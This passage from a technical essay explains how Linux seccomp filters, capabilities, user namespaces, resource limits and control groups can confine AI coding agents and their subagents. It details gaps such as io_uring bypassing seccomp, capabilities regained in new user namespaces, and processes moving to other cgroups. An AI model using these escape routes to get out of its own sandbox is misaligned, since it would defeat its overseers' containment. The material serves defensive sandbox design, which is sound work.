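When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name. The filter receives this address as a number and has no instruction for reading the text stored there. It can refuse all attempts to open files, or all attempts to open them for writing through a call that passes its flags directly. But it can't distinguish one directory from another, so it can't enforce the developer's original wish that the test script write only inside the project directory.

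Kernel developers left this ability out on purpose. If a filter could read the name and found `project/notes.txt`, another thread of the same program could replace the name after the check but before the kernel opened the file. The kernel would then open a file that the filter had never approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The numbers in the record don't have this weakness, because they are copies that the program can't change during the check.

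The same limit applies to other calls. A filter can refuse `connect` entirely, but it can't allow connections to only one server, because the server's address is also in memory. `clone3`, a newer relative of fork, takes its options from memory too, so a filter can't permit some options and refuse others. Kerrisk's *Seccomp* (2023) tentatively suggests that Landlock makes up for this limitation. Landlock, a kernel security module added in Linux 5.13, lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files. It runs its check inside the kernel, on the file the kernel has found, so later changes to the name in memory don't affect the result.

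Even a number in the record may not be enough to determine what a call will do. For `read`, the filter receives a descriptor number such as 3, which may refer to a source file in one process and a network connection in another. The developer's filter blocks new internet sockets, but a process can still use one that it inherited or received from another process. The launcher should therefore close every descriptor that the shell doesn't need.

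The Linux kernel documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes filters as a tool for reducing the amount of kernel code that a program can reach. A bug in the code behind a system call is much harder to exploit if the program can't make that call. The documentation suggests other mechanisms, such as security modules, for controlling information flow and the logic of a program's behavior. The developer's filter, for example, still allows local sockets, so a program could reach the internet indirectly through a local service.

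### Rules for writing a filter

A filter has to check the architecture before the call number, because the same processor can often run programs that number their calls differently. On a 64-bit PC, the kernel may accept both the 64-bit convention and an older 32-bit one. Number 41 means `socket` in the first and `dup`, which duplicates a file descriptor, in the second. Without the architecture check, the developer's filter would refuse a 32-bit program's harmless request to duplicate descriptor 2, because 2 is also the code for an internet socket. It would also allow the program's real request for an internet socket, which uses a different call number. The Linux kernel documentation calls omitting this check the biggest pitfall of using filters.

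The architecture code doesn't separate all conventions, though. 64-bit PCs also have x32, which uses the 64-bit processor but shorter memory addresses. It shares its `arch` value with ordinary 64-bit programs, and the kernel distinguishes the two by adding 0x40000000 to x32 call numbers. A filter that checks only for 41 would miss the x32 version of `socket`. Step 2 solves this by rejecting the whole x32 range, which few programs use.

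The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing permitted calls rather than forbidden ones. A list of forbidden calls becomes incomplete whenever a new kernel adds a dangerous call or option. It can also lose its effect after an update to the C library, through which most programs make their system calls. For example, the library's `open` function used the `open` system call up to version 2.25 but switched to `openat` in version 2.26. A filter that forbade only `open` would then have stopped working without any error message, while one that permitted only `open` would have broken programs immediately, so its author would have noticed.

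The developer's filter is mostly a list of forbidden calls, since she can't predict what her compilers and test programs will need. She can still reverse step 4 so that it permits only local sockets, which also blocks any new types that future kernels introduce. A complete list of permitted calls would protect her better but take longer to write. The `LOG` action can help her compile it, because it records each call without interrupting the program. Testing may still miss calls that a program makes only in rare situations, such as while recovering from an error, and the filter would then block them during the agent's work.

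Like no_new_privs, a filter applies to the thread that installs it, not to other threads that are already running. A harness with several threads can pass the TSYNC flag when it adds a filter, which gives all its threads the calling thread's list of filters. The kernel does this only if that list already contains every filter the other threads have, so no thread loses a restriction. If another thread has added a different filter, the call installs nothing and returns that thread's ID. TSYNC also copies the no_new_privs flag from the calling thread to the others.

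TSYNC doesn't reach helper programs that the harness started earlier, so a separate single-threaded launcher remains the simpler choice for a command-line agent.

Builders also have to account for io_uring, an interface that lets a program request many operations with few system calls. The program writes requests to a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. A request can, for example, open a file or, on newer kernels, create a socket. Since these requests aren't separate system calls, the kernel doesn't run seccomp filters on them. A filter that refuses every `socket` call therefore doesn't prevent a program from creating a socket through io_uring.

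A filter can, however, refuse the three system calls that set up, configure and operate the queue. The developer's filter needs this addition, which should cause little disruption because programs that use io_uring for speed often have a slower method to fall back on. Linux 6.6 and later also let an administrator turn io_uring off for the whole machine. The kernel applies both its ordinary permission checks and Landlock's to requests in the queue, so a Landlock restriction on files doesn't have this gap.

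### Flaws in the kernel's enforcement

The intersection argument depends on the kernel running the filters correctly on every call, and the documentation records past failures. Kernels before 4.8 lacked a check after a tracer acts. Kernels before 5.4 accepted some x32 calls under irregular numbers that a filter might not recognize, and newer kernels reject those numbers with an error.

The other failure involved a feature that suspends filters so that a privileged tool can save a running program, filters included, and restore it later. Only kernels built with support for such tools have this feature. *CVE-2022-30594*, an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that kernels before 5.17.2 didn't properly check who was allowed to use it. On a corrected kernel, a tracer needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to suspend another process's filters and must not be under seccomp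 restrictions itself. The agent's shell and its descendants always fail the second condition because they can't remove their own filters.

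## Dropped capabilities and new user namespaces

A seccomp filter blocks the same system calls for root as for any other user. A launcher can also limit which of root's powers a descendant could gain by becoming root or by running a program file that carries some of them. Linux divides these powers into capabilities, such as CAP_CHOWN, which lets a process change the owner of any file, and CAP_NET_RAW, which lets it open raw network sockets. Every descendant inherits the limit, but it doesn't carry over into a new user namespace, a partition of the kernel in which an ordinary process can hold all of root's capabilities over the partition's own resources.

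### The sets that threads and files carry

Each thread has five sets of capabilities, which the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* define as follows.

| Set | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Capabilities the thread may switch on. If it drops one, it can regain it only by executing a program that grants it. |
| Effective | Capabilities that are switched on. The kernel checks this set when the thread attempts a privileged operation. |
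| Inheritable | Capabilities that stay in reserve across execve. A program normally gets one only if its file lists it too. |
| Bounding | Upper limit on the capabilities that a program file can grant. |
| Ambient | Capabilities that an ordinary program keeps after execve. Each must also be permitted and inheritable. |

Fork copies all five sets to the child. A program file can also carry capabilities. Its permitted set lists the capabilities the program gets no matter who runs it, and its inheritable set lists those the program gets if they are also in the thread's inheritable set. Instead of an effective set, the file has a single bit that, when on, makes the new capabilities active as soon as the program starts.

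At execve, the kernel computes the thread's new capability sets from its old ones and those of the executable file. In the following rules, P, E, I, B and A are the thread's permitted, effective, inheritable, bounding and ambient sets before the call, and a prime marks the same set afterwards. Fₚ and Fᵢ are the file's permitted and inheritable sets.

- A′ = ∅ if the file is privileged, otherwise A
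- P′ = (I ∩ Fᵢ) ∪ (B ∩ Fₚ) ∪ A′
- E′ = P′ if the file's effective bit is on, otherwise A′
- I′ = I
- B′ = B

The first rule empties the ambient set if the file has capabilities or a set-user-ID or set-group-ID bit. The second builds the new permitted set by combining the capabilities in both the thread's and the file's inheritable sets, those in both the file's permitted set and the bounding set, and any left in the ambient set. The third makes either all of these capabilities effective when the program starts or only the ambient ones. The inheritable and bounding sets don't change.

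None of the rules uses the old permitted set as an input, so an ordinary user's thread loses all its permitted capabilities except the ambient ones when it starts an ordinary program.

Root gets special treatment. If the real or effective user ID is 0, the kernel acts as though the file's permitted and inheritable sets were full, and if the effective ID is 0, as though the effective bit were on. The second rule then shortens to

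P′ = I ∪ B

The same applies to a setuid program owned by root, unless its file also lists capabilities, in which case an ordinary user who runs it gets only those capabilities.

### Root with two capabilities left

Suppose a launcher runs as root with every capability permitted and nothing in its inheritable or ambient set. It removes everything from its bounding set except CAP_CHOWN and CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, which allows binding to ports below 1024, and then executes `make`.

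| Set | Launcher, after the cut | `make`, after execve |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | all | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Effective | all | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Inheritable | none | none |
| Bounding | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Ambient | none | none |

The restriction takes effect at execve, so the launcher keeps all its capabilities until then. `make` can no longer load a kernel module or set the clock, and neither can anything it starts.

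However, `make` still runs as user 0, which owns most of the system's files and so can write to them without any capability. A comment in the Linux kernel's *commoncap.c*, which implements these rules, includes the warning that "uid 0 owns too many vital files". The launcher should therefore also switch to an ordinary user ID.

### A tool that grants CAP_NET_RAW

Suppose user 1000, who has no capabilities, runs a network diagnostic tool whose file grants CAP_NET_RAW and has its effective bit on. The result depends on the bounding set and the no_new_privs flag.

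| CAP_NET_RAW in the bounding set? | no_new_privs | Result of execve | Tool has CAP_NET_RAW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | Succeeds | Yes |
| No | 0 | Fails with `EPERM` | Doesn't start |
| Yes | 1 | Succeeds | No |
| No | 1 | Fails with `EPERM` | Doesn't start |

In the second row, the intersection of the file's permitted set with the bounding set is empty, so the tool wouldn't get the capability. The kernel treats a program with the effective bit set as one that doesn't manage its own capabilities and couldn't detect that one was missing, so it refuses to start the program. According to the Linux man-pages, this guards against the risks of running such a program with less privilege than it needs, which caused the sendmail bug. If the file's effective bit were off, the tool would start without the capability.

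Under no_new_privs, the kernel computes the new permitted set as usual. Because this set is larger than the old one, the kernel then intersects the two, and the result is empty because the old set was empty. The tool still starts, but it fails when it tries to open a raw socket.

The tool in the last row fails at execve because, in the kernel source, the check of file capabilities against the bounding set comes before the one for no_new_privs. The Linux man-pages could be read to mean that the tool would start, since they state that the kernel may ignore file capabilities for the same reasons that it ignores the set-user-ID bit, including no_new_privs.

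### What makes the bounding set one-way

A child inherits its parent's bounding set at fork and keeps it across execve. A thread can read the set or drop a capability from it, but has no operation for adding one back. Taken alone, the bounding set therefore has monotone inheritance, like a list of seccomp filters. Each thread has had its own bounding set since Linux 2.6.25; before that, the whole system shared one.

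It doesn't limit everything a descendant may hold, though. The real ceiling within one user namespace is the union of the thread's permitted, inheritable and bounding sets:

P ∪ I ∪ B

No step can enlarge this union. Without calling execve, a thread can only shrink its permitted set, and it can add a capability to its inheritable set only if that capability is in its bounding set. At execve, everything in the new permitted set comes from the inheritable, bounding or ambient set, and the ambient set is a subset of the inheritable set.

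The formula shows why dropping a capability from the bounding set may not be enough. The capability stays in the thread's inheritable set if it was already there, and an ordinary user can then regain it by executing a file that lists it as inheritable. Root can regain it by executing any ordinary program, because the kernel treats every file's inheritable set as full for root. If the capability is also in the thread's permitted set, the thread can make it ambient without the kernel checking the bounding set.

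Dropping a capability from the bounding set also requires CAP_SETPCAP, so the developer's launcher, running as user 1000, would get an error if it tried. The restriction makes sense because a user who could remove CAP_SETUID from the bounding set could start a setuid program without it and recreate the conditions of the sendmail bug. The `EPERM` check wouldn't prevent this, since it applies only to files that carry capabilities. A comment in the Linux kernel source cites the same bug for the neighboring securebits flags, which also require CAP_SETPCAP.

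A launcher that does start as root has to give up its powers in the right order:

1. Drop capabilities from the bounding set while it still has CAP_SETPCAP.
2. Clear the inheritable set, which also empties the ambient set.
3. Change all its user IDs to an ordinary one. The kernel then normally clears the permitted and effective sets, but not the inheritable set.
4. Set no_new_privs, install any seccomp filters and execute the agent's command.

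After these steps, no descendant can gain a capability through execve in the user namespace where it started. The reduced bounding set is mainly a backup in case one of the other steps fails. For example, if the launcher did not set no_new_privs, `sudo` could still run a descendant as user 0, but with only the capabilities left in the bounding set.

Child processes also inherit the securebits flags. SECBIT_NOROOT stops the kernel from treating root specially at execve, and a companion flag makes that setting permanent. If a process sets the full combination of flags that the Linux man-pages recommend, it and its descendants can gain capabilities only by executing files that list them.

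### A new namespace starts with full sets

Since Linux 3.8, an unprivileged process can create a user namespace, either for itself or for a new child process. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, the process in the new namespace has every capability there and none in the old one, even if root created the new namespace.

Suppose a root launcher has followed the four steps above, emptied the bounding set and locked the securebits. The test script, now running as user 1000, moves into a new user namespace. The Linux kernel's *user_namespace.c* changes the script's credentials as follows.

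| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and effective sets | none | all |
| Inheritable and ambient sets | none | none |
| Bounding set | none | all |
| Securebits | locked | default |
| no_new_privs | 1 | 1 |
| Seccomp filters | the launcher's | the launcher's |

The rule that a dropped capability can never return to the bounding set thus holds only within one user namespace. The function that resets the capability sets changes only the process's credentials, which hold its user IDs and capabilities. The no_new_privs flag and the seccomp filter list are stored elsewhere and don't change. The flag doesn't prevent the reset, because it restricts execve and the script gained its capabilities without calling it.

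The script would normally lose its new capabilities at its next execve, because user 1000 isn't root. To keep them, it has to map its user ID to 0 inside the namespace. An unprivileged process may map only its own user ID, so the root user in the namespace is really user 1000. The real root, who owns the `sudo` file, has no ID there, so the kernel ignores the file's set-user-ID bit when a process in the namespace runs it.

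### What the new capabilities reach

Every resource that a capability protects belongs to a user namespace. To check a capability, the kernel starts with that namespace and searches upward through its parents. If it reaches the process's own namespace, it checks whether the process's effective set includes the capability. If it reaches a different namespace at the same level as the process's own or higher, it denies the request.

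When the script changes the machine name in a partition that its own namespace owns, the kernel finds a match immediately and allows the change. When the script tries to set the clock, the kernel starts its search at the initial namespace, which is above the script's own, so it finds no match and refuses.

| Operation | Capability | Result for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Edit firewall rules in a network partition it created | CAP_NET_ADMIN | Allowed |
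| Mount a temporary or overlay filesystem in its own view of the file tree | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Allowed |
| Mount a disk | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Refused |
| Set the system clock | CAP_SYS_TIME | Refused |
| Load a kernel module | CAP_SYS_MODULE | Refused |
| Bypass the permissions on another user's file | CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Refused, since the owner has no ID in the namespace |

Monotonicity therefore holds relative to a namespace. The script has no more capabilities than before over resources that already existed. It also has full power over some new resources, which the launcher couldn't have held at time t₀ because they didn't exist. The subset claim is therefore literally false, but this has little practical effect on the developer's files or network. She also keeps control of the new resources, because a process in the parent namespace has every capability in the new one if it runs under the creator's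 effective user ID, as her ordinary shell does.

This separation has failed in the past. Unix permissions can deny one group access to a file while allowing everyone else access, so a process that leaves the group gains access. Leaving a group once required privilege, but user namespaces gave ordinary users a way to do it. Linux 3.19 fixed this by requiring an unprivileged process to give up the ability to change its group list before it maps group IDs.

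Another bug affected root processes with reduced capabilities, like `make` in the first example. Such a process, if it lacked CAP_SETFCAP, the power to attach capabilities to files, could regain it in a new namespace. It could then give a program file capabilities that also took effect in the old namespace. Since Linux 5.12, the outer root can be mapped into a new namespace only if the process that created the namespace already had CAP_SETFCAP.

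### More kernel code within reach

Even if the separation works as designed, a process with these capabilities can run kernel code that previously only root could invoke. If the firewall code has a memory error, for instance, a user may be able to exploit it from a private network namespace and take over the kernel.

Kernel developers have opened this code to user namespaces one check at a time. Serge Hallyn, one of those developers, explained in a comment on LWN's *Namespaces in operation* (2013) that a capability check refers to the initial namespace unless someone has converted it. An overlooked check therefore fails safely, but every conversion opens more code to unprivileged users. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a Google report in which 44% of the kernel exploits examined needed unprivileged user namespaces. Disabling the feature would have blocked those exploits, though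 the figure doesn't measure how often attackers use them on developers' machines.

But browsers and container tools rely on user namespaces to sandbox untrusted code, hiding files and processes from it without running as root. Ubuntu and Debian long carried a patch that could turn off unprivileged user namespaces for the whole machine. According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, turning them off this way was suitable only for emergencies because it broke desktop environments, Flatpak (a system for packaging applications) and container tools.

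### Ubuntu's restriction by program

Ubuntu 23.10 and 24.04 introduced a finer restriction that uses AppArmor to control user namespaces separately for each program. It relies on the kernel's existing support for security modules that block the creation of user namespaces. An AppArmor profile can let a browser create namespaces or use capabilities inside them while other programs can't. An administrator can change these rules on a running system.

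According to Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, Ubuntu's developers searched its software archive before the 23.10 release for programs that legitimately need user namespaces and investigated which of them the restriction broke. Software from outside the archive remains a problem. A reply in the *edubuntu-bugs team mailing list archive* concerns a developer who ships a private copy of bubblewrap, a small sandboxing program. The copy has to be at a fixed location for a profile to recognize it, so if users can unpack the software anywhere, the installer has to turn the restriction off for the whole machine.

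The security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction. One weakness is that some exempted programs can start other programs, which then benefit from the exemption. Ubuntu doesn't count these bypasses as vulnerabilities, because they give a user only what most other distributions allow by default. It adds that the restriction still protects applications that an attacker can't use to reach a general-purpose shell. That is a fair defense for an application like a photo viewer, but a coding agent routinely runs shell commands, so its sandbox shouldn't depend on this restriction.

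Ubuntu 26.04 tightened the rules by turning on a setting that stops unprivileged processes from switching to a more favorable profile, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*. The contributor says the setting is off by default in the mainline kernel and all other distributions, and that it breaks almost every container manager that uses both user namespaces and AppArmor's own namespaces. LXD, Canonical's container manager, turns it off at startup.

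The older restriction still causes trouble. In January 2026, a user on an AppArmor mailing list asked why Podman, a container tool, couldn't run without root inside another container on Ubuntu 24. The reply in *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container* suggested either writing a profile for the outer container or disabling the restriction.

AppArmor itself can have bugs. In 2026, Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* announced patches for nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor's kernel code. Unprivileged local users could exploit all nine, and the possible effects included removing security controls and becoming root.

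### A proposal to limit the capabilities instead

In May 2024, the developer Jonathan Calmels proposed letting processes create user namespaces but limiting the capabilities they receive there. When Casey Schaufler criticized the idea, Calmels asked how he could keep his users from gaining CAP_NET_ADMIN in their namespaces today. The bounding set can't prevent this, because the kernel refills it when a process enters a new user namespace.

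The second version of his patches gives each thread a sixth capability set, which starts out full. When a thread creates a user namespace, the kernel copies this set into the new permitted, effective and bounding sets instead of filling them. In the patch's example, a program removes CAP_SYS_RAWIO from the sixth set and starts another program in a new namespace. The second program has every capability except CAP_SYS_RAWIO.

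A process could remove capabilities from the new set without CAP_SETPCAP, so the developer's unprivileged launcher could do this. An ordinary process couldn't restore what it had removed, and a nested namespace could never get more capabilities than its parent. The patches would thus extend monotone inheritance across namespaces. Removing a capability from the bounding set wouldn't automatically remove it from the new set, but another patch in the series added a securebit to link the two.

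Other kernel developers questioned both the need and the design. Calmels had written that most distributions restrict user namespaces or refuse to enable them, and Biederman (2024) replied that this sounded "about 5 years out of date." Calmels answered with a list of switches that let administrators restrict the feature in Red Hat, Arch, Debian and Ubuntu systems. The list doesn't show that most distributions restrict it by default, but Ubuntu's restriction is recent, so Biederman was wrong to treat the issue as settled.

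Schaufler (2024) objected that it wasn't clear what problem the new capability set would solve, and that capabilities were already too complicated for most developers. He later accepted the aim but criticized the approach, because he preferred a limit built into user namespaces to a special-purpose addition to the capability system. Calmels agreed that an option on the call that creates a namespace would also make sense.

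In the introduction to the second version of *Introduce user namespace capabilities*, Calmels (2024) explained why he had kept the new set. An option on the call would help only if every program that creates namespaces adopted it. A service manager also needs to restrict the namespaces that its descendant processes will create. That requires inheritance rules, which capability sets already have. This argument is strong in the case of agent sandboxes, because the launcher can't rewrite the programs that the agent will run.

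Josef Bacik, another kernel developer, asked where the tests were. Calmels replied that he hadn't had time for them and that they should follow once everyone agreed on the behavior. The patches had not reached the kernel by version 6.18.5, whose source has no operation for changing such a set.

The developer can still prevent new user namespaces on any distribution by adding rules to her seccomp filter. The filter has to refuse `unshare` and `clone` whenever their flags request a user namespace. It must refuse `clone3` entirely, because it can't read that call's options, and should return the error for a missing system call so that the C library falls back on `clone`. It should also refuse `setns`, which lets a process join an existing namespace. With these rules, a browser in her test suite may have to run without its own sandbox. If the launcher relies on a user namespace, as bubblewrap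 often does, it has to create the namespace before it installs the filter.

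## Resource limits that bind each process but not their sum

The restrictions described so far determine which actions a process may take, but not how much memory or processor time it may use. A faulty test that keeps allocating memory can freeze the developer's machine without opening a forbidden file or socket. Linux has resource limits to prevent this. Every child inherits them, and an unprivileged child can't raise them. However, most of them apply to each process separately, so several processes together can use far more than any one could.

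### Soft and hard limits

According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, a process has a soft limit and a hard limit for each resource. The kernel enforces the soft limit, which an unprivileged process can set anywhere from zero up to the hard limit. An unprivileged process can also lower its hard limit, but it can't raise it again.

Suppose the developer's launcher, running as user 1000, sets its soft and hard limits on address space (`RLIMIT_AS`) to 2 GiB and then becomes the agent's shell. Address space is all the memory a process has mapped, including memory it has not used yet. Fork copies the limits and execve keeps them, so every program the shell starts has a limit of 2 GiB or less. A request that would exceed the limit fails with `ENOMEM`.

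Resource limits therefore have monotone inheritance. They also apply to every thread in a process, so a multithreaded harness can't leave one thread unrestricted by mistake, as it can with no_new_privs.

A process can raise a hard limit only if it has the CAP_SYS_RESOURCE capability in the initial user namespace. A test script that creates its own user namespace gets the capability only in that namespace, so it still can't raise its hard limits.

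The `prlimit` system call can change the limits of another running process. The caller needs CAP_SYS_RESOURCE in that process's user namespace, or all of the process's user and group IDs must match the caller's real ones. A harness can therefore tighten the limits of a helper it has already started, which it can't do with a seccomp filter. But a program the agent starts can also lower the limits of the harness or the developer's editor, and the developer can't raise the hard limits again without privilege. Her seccomp filter can prevent this by allowing `prlimit` only if the first argument is 0, which stands for the calling process.

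### Nine processes under the same limits

Suppose the shell starts eight test programs, and all nine processes map as much memory as they can. Each stays within the 2 GiB limit that the children inherited from the shell, but together they map 18 GiB. In general, n processes with a limit of L each can map n × L in total, and the address-space limit does not restrict n.

The table shows what nine processes can use together under some typical limits.

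| Limit | What the kernel counts | Value | Total for nine processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_AS` | Address space of one process | 2 GiB | 18 GiB |
| `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | File descriptors of one process | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | Processor time of one process | 60 seconds | 540 seconds |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | Threads of one user | 200 | 200, including the user's other programs |

The limit on processor time is even weaker than it appears in the table. At the soft limit, the kernel sends the process a signal, which the program can catch and survive. At the hard limit, the kernel kills the process. Before then, the process can start a child, whose count of processor time begins at zero. A chain of such children can run indefinitely, even if only one exists at a time.

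Some limits don't even bound what a single process uses. `RLIMIT_FSIZE` restricts the size of each file, so one process can still fill the disk with many files. `RLIMIT_RSS` was meant to limit physical memory, but it has no effect on current kernels.

### A process count shared by the whole account

`RLIMIT_NPROC` does bound a total, but it counts threads by user account. When a process calls `fork`, the kernel compares the caller's limit with the number of threads under the caller's real user ID, whichever program started them. If the number has reached the limit, `fork` fails with `EAGAIN`. The kernel exempts processes whose real user ID is 0 and those with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`.

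Suppose the developer's desktop programs already have 500 threads, and she gives each of two agents under her account a limit of 600. The agents can start 100 more threads between them, not 100 each. If one agent uses all 100, the other can't start `make`. She can still open a browser that adds another 120 threads, because the browser's own limit is higher, but then neither agent can start anything until the total falls below 600.

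Containers used to have the same problem. *Count rlimits in each user namespace* (Gladkov, 2021) describes a service that runs a program as the same user in two containers. The program never forks, so the service limits it to one process. The second copy fails to start because the user already has a process in the first container. *Clarify that nproc is not for per container* (Zhang) added a warning to Docker's documentation that this limit applies per user, not per container.

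Gladkov's patches, now in the Linux kernel, give a user a separate process count in each user namespace. Starting a process raises the count in its own namespace and in every namespace above it, and the kernel refuses the fork if any of these counts is over its limit. In the example, each container's count is 1, and the count above them is 2, which only has to stay within the service's limit. A process can't get around its old limit by creating a new namespace, because the kernel records the creator's limit as a ceiling on that namespace (Gladkov, *Reimplement RLIMIT_NPROC on top of ucounts*, 2021). A launcher that creates a user namespace for each agent therefore gives each agent its own process count.

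A limit on the number of processes also caps their combined memory, but not at a useful level. Two hundred processes limited to 2 GiB each could map 400 GiB. To cap the total at 2 GiB, the developer would have to limit each process to about 10 MiB, which is too little for a compiler.

### Control groups count the whole tree

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel can measure and limit. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents the current version. The groups form a tree, every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in its parent's group. Each group is a directory in a special filesystem, and files in that directory hold its limits.

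If the launcher runs in a group with `memory.max` set to 2 GiB, all nine processes together can use about 2 GiB. They can still map more, because the kernel counts memory only when a process uses it. When the group reaches its limit, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached file data. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group. The `memory.high` setting slows the processes down instead of killing them. Heo calls the accounting "not completely water-tight", and memory use may briefly exceed the limit.

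Other files control other resources:

- `pids.max` limits the number of threads in the group, whatever their user ID, so the developer's browser no longer affects her agents.
- `cpu.max` limits processor time per period, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100. It sets a rate and not a total, but `cpu.stat` reports the total that the group has used. A harness could read it and stop the group when a budget runs out.
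- `cgroup.kill` stops every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that are forking at that moment.

Let U(g) be the memory that group g and all its subgroups use, and M(g) the group's limit. Apart from the brief excesses, the kernel enforces

U(g) ≤ M(g)

at every level of the tree. A subgroup's limit can be a larger number than its parent's, but the subgroup still can't use more than the parent's limit allows. The limits of several subgroups can also add up to more than the parent has, as in this example:

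| Group | `memory.max` | In use | Can still grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent` | 4 GiB | 3.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| `agent/main` | 2 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| `agent/sub1` | 3 GiB | 2.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| `agent/sub2` | 3 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |

The second subagent is far below its own limit, but it shares the last 0.5 GiB with the others. If it needs more, the kernel may kill a process anywhere under `agent`, including one of the main agent's. Limits of 1, 1.5 and 1.5 GiB would prevent this, but then no agent could use memory that another left unused. The main agent has its own subgroup because a group that divides memory among subgroups can't contain processes itself.

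### Who can set up the groups

On most systems, only root can create groups at the top of the tree. Root can delegate a group by giving a user write access to its directory and to the files that list its processes and control its subgroups. The user can then create subgroups and set their limits. Root keeps control of the delegated group's own limit files, so nothing the user does in the subgroups can raise the total. On many distributions, systemd delegates a group to each logged-in user, and the developer's launcher can create the agent's group inside it.

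Docker sets up the group for each container, but by default it leaves the container's use of processor time unlimited, according to Docker's documentation.

To move a process between control groups, an unprivileged user needs write access to the process lists of the destination group and of the closest ancestor shared by both groups. This prevents the user from moving a process out of the delegated part of the tree, but not from moving it within that part. If the agent's commands run as user 1000 and can write to these files, a test program can move from the subagent's group to one with a higher limit, or raise the subagent's limit. Membership in a control group is therefore a weaker restriction than a seccomp filter, which a process cannot remove.

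The developer's original rule lets the test script write only inside the project directory. This closes the gap if the sandbox also enforces the rule for the cgroup filesystem. The kernel also has cgroup namespaces, which restrict a process's view to one part of the cgroup tree. If the administrator mounts the filesystem with the `nsdelegate` option, a process inside such a namespace can't change the limits at the top of that part or move processes into or out of it.

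### How much memory coding agents need

A sensible limit is hard to set because a coding agent's memory use changes quickly. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 runs of software engineering tasks, 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the study recorded memory and processor use every second.

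The harness used a steady 185 MB or so. Tool calls raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the highest peaks reached 4 GB. Most peaks lasted only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Memory use depended more on the command than on the tool, since Git operations added 13.5 MB on average while test runs with Haiku added 518 MB at the 95th percentile. Processor use was low, averaging 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM.

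A fixed memory limit for the whole container works poorly for this pattern. Setting it to peak usage leaves more than 90% of the memory idle most of the time, but if it is near the average, the kernel kills processes during test runs and the agent may lose its conversation history. Past runs are also a poor guide to the right limit, since three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions.

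Zheng and colleagues therefore built a prototype that gives each tool call its own control group inside the agent's group. A wrapper around the shell creates this subgroup, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory use and removes the subgroup afterwards. The wrapper sets the memory limit based on whether the agent has said the command will need much memory, which it can do in advance. When memory runs short, small programs loaded into the kernel slow down or freeze less important commands instead of killing them. If the kernel still has to kill a command, the wrapper returns a message to the agent with the command's memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

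The researchers tested the prototype by replaying three recorded memory traces at 50 times their original speed. The traces needed about 1,233 MB together, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the prototype, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With it, all three finished, and the most important one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the prototype cut that process's 95th-percentile wait for memory from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

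These results support slowing processes down rather than killing them, but the test was small and used a specially patched kernel. It also involved no live agents, so it couldn't show whether agents predict their memory needs well or respond sensibly to the feedback.

The design also doesn't give a subagent its own budget, although calls to subagents lasted about 18 seconds on average and took 17% of all tool time in the Haiku runs. The wrapper creates a group for each shell command, so a subagent that runs ten commands gets ten groups, and only the main agent's limit covers their total. A harness could fix this by adding a level to the tree, with one group per subagent and the command groups inside it.

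### Copying a prohibition and dividing a budget

A parent can copy a prohibition to any number of children without weakening it. If none of eight children may open an internet socket, they can't open one by working together either. More generally, if each child's permissions lie within a set P, so does their union. Resource use adds up, so eight children with a limit of L each can use 8L in total.

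A parent with a budget of R therefore has to divide it. If it keeps r₀ for itself and gives its n children r₁ to rₙ, the shares must satisfy

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ R

A control group instead lets the child processes share one limit. This wastes less than separate limits, but one subagent can use up what the others need.

The kernel can't account for everything an agent uses this way. Much of a subagent's cost comes from tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the kernel doesn't count those. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which every agent is a process and starts subagents with fork. Kernel limits would follow the tree of agents exactly, but each child also starts with a fresh context window. If each child inherited its own copy of its parent's token allowance, the total would multiply just as address space does.

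Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, make the division an explicit rule by requiring the budgets an agent delegates to stay within its own. They report no violations in their delegation experiment, which *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes as a pipeline of three agents working on 50 topics. The result is therefore evidence that the bookkeeping works at a small scale.

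The same paper discusses an earlier system, *Token Budgets*, which represents a budget as a Rust object. The harness can hand the object to a subagent, but the compiler rejects code that copies it or spends from it after handing it over. This check covers only the program's own code. A harness that may crash and restart also needs a stored record of the budgets it has already given out, or it could issue the same one twice.

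## Codex CLI and Claude Code: which process is restricted and what a subagent inherits

The kernel mechanisms above restrict a process and its descendants. Whether they also restrict a subagent depends on which process the harness applies them to. Codex CLI restricts each shell command separately and leaves the harness unrestricted. Its subagents are extra conversations inside the same harness, so the kernel passes no restrictions from the main agent to a subagent. The harness must set the restrictions again for every command a subagent runs.

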